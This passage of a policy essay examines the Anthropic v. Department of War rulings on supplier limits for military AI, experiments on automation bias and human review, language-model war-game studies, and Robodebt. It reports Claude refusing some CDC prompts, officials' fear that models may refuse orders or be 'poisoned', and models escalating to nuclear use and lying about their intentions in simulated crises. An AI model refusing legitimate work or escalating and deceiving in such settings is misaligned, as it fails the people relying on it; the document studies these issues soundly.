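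The records contain much less about who supervises whom. OpenAI's amendment has a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The documents released so far for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government has not yet released their agreements for classified networks, which may include one.

Supervision matters most where a company claims a right to refuse some uses of its tools. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the strike on the Iranian girls' school, he said he did not know. A company without that knowledge can write limits into a contract, but it will struggle to tell whether its customer has crossed them.

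## Anthropic v. Department of War: who may limit military use

Anthropic's lawsuits against the Department of War produced the best public evidence of how a supplier's limits on military AI operate in practice. Two federal courts reached opposite results under different laws. Much of the chronology below comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

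### From contract talks to a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of War's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret clearance. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms of use banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and nobody at the department recorded a concern that Anthropic was a security risk.

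In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two bans. From December Amodei exchanged draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, in polite emails. Amodei wrote that the limits came from knowing how the models fail, not from doubts about how the department ran its operations. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

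Both sides also argued in public. Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" memorandum in January, and Amodei published a long essay calling for hard limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had many other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that the company is both dangerous and indispensable.

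Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that relied on it six months' grace. Just over an hour later, Hegseth told the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred any company that did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Claude was running inside Maven when the war with Iran began the following day.

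On 2 March, one business day after the posts, Michael wrote a four-page memo that remained the government's entire rationale. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and the next day Anthropic received notices under two statutes, Section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That same morning, Michael had emailed Amodei to say that "we are very close here" on a contract. On 5 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days and to write the ban into suppliers' contracts.

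Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 Act to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI in wartime. Anthropic had pointed out that the department required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

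### How much of a veto did Anthropic have?

Hegseth's word "veto" could refer to several powers, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

The bans on surveillance and autonomous warfare were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical way to enforce the bans. If an officer had used Claude to direct an autonomous drone, the company would have found out only if someone told it.

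In his memo, Michael warned of a far greater power, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Anthropic's staff testified that a deployed model does not change, that the company cannot access it or shut it down, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. Although these witnesses worked for Anthropic, the department had strong reason to contradict them and offered no evidence that they were wrong. It argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

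Anthropic has real power over how it trains each model. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem.

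Michael also accused Anthropic of wanting to approve operations. He said the company's leaders told officials at a December meeting to call in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its terms of use. By Michael's account, officials would have had to call only about uses the contract prohibited. Still, a general who had to call the company during an attack would depend on whoever answered, and this was the closest Anthropic came in the dispute to claiming a share of command.

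An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the appeal ruling, cites press reports that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Nobody has shown that Anthropic tried to stop anything, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. Still, an officer who heard about the question could reasonably wonder what the company would do next time.

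### Two laws and two rulings

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company by two votes to one.

| | District court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | President's order, Hegseth's post, Section 3252 designation | Designation under the 2018 Act |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
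| Type of risk | Sabotage or other subversion | Sabotage or other manipulation |
| Did Anthropic qualify? | No, because it stated its limits openly | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| When Anthropic should have had its say | Before the measures | Afterwards was enough |
| Result | Court set the measures aside | Designation stands |

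Much of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that this means covert attacks. She reasoned that if a supplier became an adversary by asking questions and bargaining stubbornly, the definition would not restrain the Secretary.

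The 2018 Act refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes him as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On his reading, Anthropic meets the definition by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company might have no off switch, but wrote that it shapes each new version and that the department cannot rely on models "trapped in amber".

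Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She interpreted "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it covers only intentional subversion and deceit. In her view, Congress did not mean the Act to apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. The Clearinghouse summary reports that she argued Anthropic did fall within the definition. This is almost certainly an error, since it contradicts the passages Bot Mutiny quotes and would have been a reason to side with the majority.

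Katsas has a good argument from the text, because Congress had already written "adversary" into Section 3252 and chose different words in 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, and that Congress's own words point to other threats. The consequences also favour Henderson. Every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading a Secretary could treat any of them as a supply-chain risk if he determined that excluding the company was necessary and no milder measure was reasonably available. OpenAI, which runs its own filters on the department's system and can update them, seems to fit the definition at least as well as Anthropic. CCIA, a trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)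 of the uncertainty this creates for contractors. It supported Anthropic in court, but its worry follows directly from the ruling.

### Punishment or procurement?

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252. The two courts do disagree about why the government acted.

Under the First Amendment, once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for a government measure, officials must prove that they would have acted anyway. Lin held that they had not proved this. Anthropic's two bans had been in place for two years without trouble, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. In his memo, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. Katsas found instead that the department acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term that the department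 considered essential.

Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's view. It made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted the new terms, and Hegseth delivered it two days before Amodei's public refusal. But the refusal does not explain why the agency that regulates housing finance had to drop Claude, or why a firm that sells boots to the army could no longer do business with Anthropic. As Lin noted, the department's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on commerce with the company. The most likely explanation is that the refusal led to the exclusion, and anger at the public criticism made it punitive.

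The judges also disagreed about when Anthropic should have had a chance to respond. Lin thought it should have had one before the department acted, partly because it could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the department could act first because the matter was urgent. Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March, replied, and lost its request for reconsideration in June. HMRC also acted first when it stopped families' payments before asking for evidence, but Anthropic had lawyers who won a temporary order within three weeks.

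Lin found that the department had also skipped its internal checks. Its regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while negotiating the contract. The law also requires the Secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered, and Hegseth discussed none in his letters to the committees. This is a serious failing because Congress relies heavily on what the department tells it. Under the 2018 Act, by contrast, the majority allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude.

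### After the rulings

If both rulings stand, civil agencies may use Claude and companies may trade freely with Anthropic, but the department can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

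Neither court decided whether a company ought to hold a private veto. Lin accepted that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her ruling does not require it to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms. If Hegseth had ended the contract and bought from someone else, Anthropic would have had far fewer grounds to sue. The D.C. Circuit decided that the Secretary may exclude a supplier that insists on limits, but it did not decide that the supplier was wrong to insist.

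The courts also did not need to rule on Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act. If the government could lawfully force a company to supply its model without usage limits, no supplier would have a veto over how the military used it.

### The department's case

The department's first argument is that voters can remove a president but not a company's directors. Anthropic can also tighten or relax its terms at each contract renewal, and a later chief executive may have worse judgement than Amodei.

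Someone also has to interpret the limits, because people disagree about when a weapon is autonomous and when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance. If Anthropic's interpretation prevails, the company decides whether some operations may go ahead, but limits that the department interprets for itself restrain it very little. A court could settle the meaning, as it does for other contracts, but not in time for an urgent operation.

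The problem grows with the number of suppliers. A system such as Maven combines products from several companies. If each company could prohibit a few lawful uses, the armed forces could use the system only in ways that all of the companies allowed.

Another risk is that the model won't work when soldiers need it. This argument does not depend on the department's original claim about an off switch, which collapsed. No test can cover every situation, and a model that has learned a company's principles may refuse an order in circumstances that nobody tested. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lawfare describes a related fear among officials, that undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's "private view of morality" could endanger troops and civilians.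 Lin answered that the same is true of any supplier's model. That is a good reason not to single out Anthropic, but it does not remove the risk for commanders.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief supporting the department in the D.C. Circuit, while fifteen supported Anthropic. In a later statement, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) grants that Lin was right not to let the words "national security" end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a "mission-critical" supplier stays in the system but "reserves control over lawful military uses".

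This distinction between a company leaving and a company staying on its own terms is the department's strongest argument. But it is a reason to end a contract rather than to blacklist a company, and Anthropic had offered to leave.

### What Anthropic's defenders can say

The natural reply to Hegseth is that Anthropic was refusing to sell, like a printer who turns down a government leaflet, and was not commanding anyone. Anthropic could not choose a target or redirect a strike, and the evidence suggests it could not have stopped one already under way. If Hegseth had many other suppliers, the refusal did the country little harm.

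He may have been too optimistic about that. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it offered for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA soon began using it, while government lawyers were still defending the measures against the company. The government's need for the model makes Anthropic's refusals more like a veto, but it also makes it harder to believe that officials saw the company as a likely saboteur.

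A second reply is that the executive's wishes do not have the force of a statute. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". But the Constitution divides authority over the armed forces between the president and Congress, and Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to accept every lawful use. Feaver's "right to be wrong" does not oblige a private company to supply whatever civilian leaders want. This is a strong objection to Hegseth's ban on commerce with Anthropic, but not to a government decision to buy from another company. Lin also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority to tell agencies to stop using its products.

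Anthropic's defenders can also cite Amodei's point that surveillance law lags behind the technology, which is convincing for the bulk data that agencies buy without a warrant. That is a reason for someone to reconsider the rules on surveillance, but not for a supplier in particular to do so, since almost any company can say that a law it dislikes is out of date.

### Leaving it to Congress

Someone who accepts that point could still argue, against both sides, that Congress should decide. Congress could prohibit the uses that Anthropic fears, which would make the company's limits unnecessary, or it could authorise those uses and forbid suppliers of essential systems to add their own limits. In either case, voters would know that Congress was responsible.

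The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, a taxpayers' group, made a similar objection in a brief. Its lawyers at BCLP argued that the government's actions lacked an "intelligible principle", the guidance that American constitutional law requires Congress to provide when it delegates power. The D.C. Circuit's interpretation illustrates the concern, because if nearly every AI supplier counts as a potential risk, the Secretary decides which suppliers' limits to tolerate, and the Act gives him little guidance.

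Congress might not legislate on military AI. Its main proposals were still bills in early December, and the department keeps signing contracts, so someone has to decide which uses to allow in the meantime. For most military uses, the elected executive should decide, since a president can at least be held to account for bad choices. Domestic surveillance is an exception because the executive is itself the danger, and people who do not know that an agency is watching them cannot contest it. There, a supplier's refusal is better than no limit, though it is a poor substitute for a statute.

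Suppliers could also make their refusals less arbitrary by publishing them and fixing them for the length of a contract, with any exceptions agreed in advance. Commanders would then know what they were buying and would not have to call the supplier for permission. This would not satisfy people who think suppliers should have no say, but it would remove much of the operational risk.

### Depending on suppliers

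A different response is to make the state less dependent on any company. Toh and Mullins propose rebuilding public capacity for this reason.

The court record offers some support for the idea. Katsas wrote that the department could not rely on models "trapped in amber", which implies that it needs some company to train its next model. Excluding Anthropic does not remove that need, and it makes the department more reliant on the remaining suppliers. The episode also suggests that the department lacked expertise or did not use what it had. Its under secretary for research and engineering warned of remote control that Anthropic did not have, and nobody corrected him before Hegseth signed the designation.

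Public capacity could range from a few dozen officials who can test a model and question its maker to a model that the government trains itself. Better testing would be cheaper and would directly address the fear of hidden refusals. A government model would end the private veto but would probably lag behind the best commercial models, which is the trade-off between competence and control that Johansen and Kruck describe. Because no outside company could then refuse, Congress would need to settle the limits first.

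### What other countries can learn

The rulings will have little bearing on similar cases outside the United States, because Lin relied heavily on American free-speech law and the D.C. Circuit on the wording of one American statute. A British or German court would apply neither, and might see a similar case as only an ordinary dispute over a government contract.

The evidence about how the technology works is more useful abroad. It shows any defence ministry that a supplier may be unable to see how its model is used, and that the supplier has more influence through training than through a contract. Both points depend on the arrangement, since a company that runs the model on its own servers can monitor and block much more than Anthropic could.

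Most countries have no company that makes the most capable models, so their armed forces must accept limits written by a foreign firm that answers to another government. The American courts never had to consider this problem. Hegseth's post made no exception for foreign companies. If it had stood, a European arms manufacturer that supplied the US military would have had to stop doing business with Anthropic, even if its own government wanted it to use Claude.

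## Experiments on human oversight and machine judgement

Officers will go on approving what military software proposes, whoever wins the dispute over Claude. Admiral Cooper's promise that humans will make the final decisions means little if those humans approve almost everything they see. Experiments give some idea of how closely people check a machine's advice.

Automation bias is only one way for a reviewer to fail. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable, and it can be just as deadly. When a US warship shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected that output, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

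### Officials and advice they already agree with

In 2023, the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments on public decisions. Participants assessed teachers and received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first two studies, with 605 and 904 members of the public, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that they had found no automation bias, though the result would have been the same if participants had trusted both the algorithm and the expert too much.

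In the second study, members of the public were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whichever adviser had made it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. Their third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and did not find it. Those officials took part shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, which may have made them more cautious. It is not known whether officials would do as well once the scandal was no longer fresh in their minds.

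In *‘Just like I thought’*, a 2023 experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers selectively trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuition. Explaining a recommendation did not make them trust it more. Officers who judge recommendations this way will catch some of a machine's mistakes. But they will also overrule it when it is right and they are prejudiced, so even a fair system will not reliably correct their biases.

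### Friend or enemy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a military task. Each participant saw ten aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

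In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answer 23% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with a 25% chance, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. They explain this by the overconfidence that often comes with a little knowledge.

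About half of the AI's advice was right, so changing an answer to follow it was not always a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 out of five aircraft, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The study is therefore better evidence of who defers to AI than of who defers too much.

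Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of the same age from the earlier survey who had also been to university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye. After adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI, they estimate that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Cadets also, sensibly, changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing.

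Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference but accept that they cannot prove it. It may also matter that the academy selects its students, that the cadets were volunteers, and that the public answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%. The adjustment should remove some of that advantage, but a five-round practice score is a crude measure of skill.

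The cadets were better than the public at resisting bad advice, but no better at accepting good advice. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, the cadets wrongly accepted its advice 20 times and wrongly rejected it 229 times, compared with 143 and 718 times for the public. Rejections of correct advice made up about 45% of all disagreements in both groups. Some of these rejections were reasonable, since a cadet who is usually right has reason to trust her own judgement over a machine of unknown accuracy.

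No lives depended on these participants' decisions, and the cadets were working for a bonus of 0.1% of their course marks. The adviser gave only a one-word verdict. A language model can give long, fluent reasons and answer objections, and the aircraft experiments did not test whether that makes wrong advice more persuasive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, but that its strength varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions. An error rate from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often people in a particular office or headquarters will make the same mistake.

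Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Human reviewers may therefore pay less attention when a machine is more reliable.

### When a reviewer makes things worse

Both kinds of bias matter, but not equally. Suppose, for example, that a machine decides 10,000 cases and gets 5% wrong. A reviewer checks every case, correcting 40% of the machine's errors but wrongly overturning 3% of its correct outputs.

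| | Cases | What the reviewer changes | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine was wrong | 500 | Corrects 200 | 300 |
| Machine was right | 9,500 | Wrongly overturns 285 | 285 |
| Total | 10,000 | 485 | 585 |

The agency has paid someone to review 10,000 files, and the error rate has risen from 5% to 5.85%, which is 85 more mistakes than the machine would have made alone. The reviewer would still look conscientious because she intervened 485 times.

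In general, the error rate after human review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. If the machine is right 19 times out of 20, *c* must be more than 19 times *f*. Automation bias lowers *c* and algorithm aversion raises *f*, so in this example a rise of one percentage point in *f* adds as many errors as a fall of 19 points in *c*.

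Several changes would make the review worthwhile:

- The reviewer could correct more of the machine's errors. She would need to catch over 57% of them, perhaps with more time or with records that the machine lacks.
- She could overturn fewer correct outputs. The rate would have to fall from 3% to below about 2.1%, for instance by requiring a colleague to agree before she changes anything.
- The agency could send her only the doubtful cases. Suppose the machine can pick out 1,000 cases that contain 300 of its 500 errors. With the same habits as before, she would correct 120 errors and introduce 21, which brings the final error rate down to 4.01% for a tenth of the work.

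Targeted review looks best, but it depends on the machine giving low confidence scores to the cases it gets wrong. The other 200 errors would go through unreviewed, and they might fall mostly on one group of people.

General review becomes harder to justify on grounds of accuracy as machines improve. If a machine erred in only 1% of cases, a reviewer who overturned 3% of its correct outputs would add more errors than she removed, even if she caught all of its mistakes.

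The result also depends on the weight given to each kind of error. If all 10,000 cases were proposals to refuse a benefit, the reviewer would overturn 200 wrongful refusals but also approve payments to 285 families that were not entitled. This would be worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

### Does review protect the public or the agency?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone obeys them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) makes two objections. First, the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot reliably protect the public against a machine's errors, biases and inflexibility, as such rules require. Second, the rules give governments a false sense of security. An agency that would hesitate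 to adopt a flawed system may adopt it if a caseworker has to sign each decision. When something goes wrong, the caseworker takes the blame instead of the vendor and the policymakers who chose the system.

The first objection now seems a little too broad, because the cadets rejected most of the wrong advice they received, at least on a task they could check by eye. But the arithmetic supports Green in another way, since a reviewer who is good at spotting errors can still make the results worse.

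The second objection is more troubling because it does not depend on how well people perform. Europe's legal duties of oversight, for example, deal extensively with the competence and authority of the person overseeing the system, but a minister could meet them all without having to explain why the agency bought it.

A defender of human review can answer that accuracy is not its only purpose, because a claimant also needs someone accountable for the result. On this view, review may be worth having even if it leaves the error rate unchanged or slightly raises it.

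Accountability may also make people better reviewers. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and use more information, which weakens automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites similar evidence and suggests this effect matters most for decision-makers in public view, such as elected judges.

The effect of accountability, however, depends on what people have to account for. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people blame a harmful action more than an equally harmful failure to act. A caseworker who wrongly overrides the machine must explain what she did, while one who accepts a bad output can say that she followed the system. If managers ask only about wrongful overrides, caseworkers will learn to defer to the machine. To prevent this, managers would also have to review a sample of the outputs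 that caseworkers accepted.

The reply therefore justifies human review only if the reviewer has real power and is not the only person who answers for the outcome. In the Child Benefit case, caseworkers could hardly have answered for moving the payroll check, since they did not make that decision. Green would put the burden on institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve it. That would not help the individual claimant, who still needs someone to hear her case, but an agency could reasonably provide that hearing as well.

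### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments on reviewers take the machine's advice as given. Another group of researchers has studied what language models would choose if they were in command, with no human reviewer.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had AI models that are now several generations old play invented countries in a war game. Most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases a game ended with the use of nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. The study was an early warning, but on its own it could not show whether people would have done better.

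In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. They also failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents. This is the most useful design of its kind because both groups faced the same crisis, although experts playing a game may not act as leaders would in a real one.

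In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, but could lie.

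In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on the battlefield rather than on the enemy's homeland. The table shows the share of each model's games in which the model reached at least a given level.

| | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
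| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne's scale ranks a threat to destroy the enemy's homeland above a strike on the battlefield, so the first column would include a model that only made the threat. All-out war happened three times, but only Gemini chose it, in one game. The other two cases came from a rule that sometimes turned a move into a more violent one by accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a nuclear campaign in one of those games and a final nuclear warning in the other.

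Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. Threats also did little to calm the other side, which de-escalated only a quarter of the time after a move at the nuclear level.

In games with no fixed end, GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. When the scenario set a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75% of its games. Payne reasonably concludes that a safety test under one kind of time pressure may be a poor guide to behaviour under another. He also acknowledges that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have caused part of the change.

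### Why one study found so much more nuclear use

A larger study seems to contradict Payne. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. About half the scenarios concerned a crisis that might escalate. In those, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, although they threatened to do so in 8% to 22% of answers. Both studies tested GPT-5.2.

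Part of the gap arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, in which the two sides together made about 31 decisions on average. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include at least one nuclear strike. This calculation is rough because moves in a game depend on each other, but it shows how an advisor that seems safe in any single answer could become dangerous over a long crisis.

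The rest may come from Payne's rules. Territory went to whichever side escalated more, and a side that gained enough of it won. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they could learn that escalating won territory. If only one side launched an all-out nuclear attack, it did not automatically lose. The leaders' profiles also encouraged escalation, since one of them was a dramatic gambler who had staked his reputation on defying his rival. A human player who wanted to win might have behaved similarly, and Payne had no human players for comparison.

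Jensen and colleagues avoid some of these problems, but they had no human answers either. Their fixed options also left out steps a real government would try, such as private signals or consulting allies. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time proposed cooperation with conditions.

The answers depended heavily on which country the model was advising. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. This may partly reflect countries' own nuclear policies, as models often cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and the option of a nuclear strike made less difference, at most about eight percentage points.

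### What a game leaves out

In a real command, a model would not hold the launch codes. Its output would pass through analysts, lawyers, commanders and perhaps a president, and any of them could ignore it, telephone the other side or wait. Fear also restrains people. Payne suggests that the horror of Hiroshima may help to hold leaders back, and that a model might not acquire that horror from text. No simulation can test whether advice from a model without fear would make a frightened president bolder, because that depends on the president.

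An armed force might also give a model its own instructions, classified documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system may behave differently from the versions they tested. Newer models have since replaced those versions, so the exact percentages will date quickly. For both reasons, a planner should not read 86% or 2% as the chance that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike.

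Jensen and colleagues found that the same model often gives different answers to the same question. They asked every question five times, with the options in a different order. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some runs and something milder on others.

In the Dutch police experiment, officers followed the advice that matched what they already thought, which suggests how human oversight could fail in a military headquarters. A staff officer who favours a strike but gets a recommendation against it from a model can query the model again. After a few attempts she may well get a recommendation she agrees with, and her commander will see only that one unless someone has kept a record of the others.

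## What happened where agencies and armed forces used these systems

In an experiment, the researchers know from the start which aircraft are hostile, but a benefits agency may need years to discover which of its decisions were wrong, and an army may never find out. Most of what the public knows about systems in real use comes from courts, auditors, official inquiries and journalists, who usually start looking because someone has complained.

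### False debts in Australia

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's government used an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to reclaim benefits it thought it had overpaid as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually gave only an annual total. The scheme divided the total by the number of fortnights and assumed the person had earned the same amount in each one, a method called income averaging.

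Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting that she was earning nothing. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the agency concludes that it overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight and bills her for A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

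Income averaging works only for people whose pay never changes. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, explained in The Conversation that many people on benefits do not work standard full-time hours, and that students' earnings are especially uneven because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but staff had usually checked the result. Robodebt dropped most of those checks and left people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

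The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reports.

Many people who appealed against their Robodebt debts won, but the rule stayed the same for everyone else. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme carried on. The tribunal did not publish those decisions, and the department did not appeal against them, which would have brought the question before a court. The rule ended only after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court with help from legal aid lawyers. The government conceded, and in November 2019 the court declared the debt unlawful.

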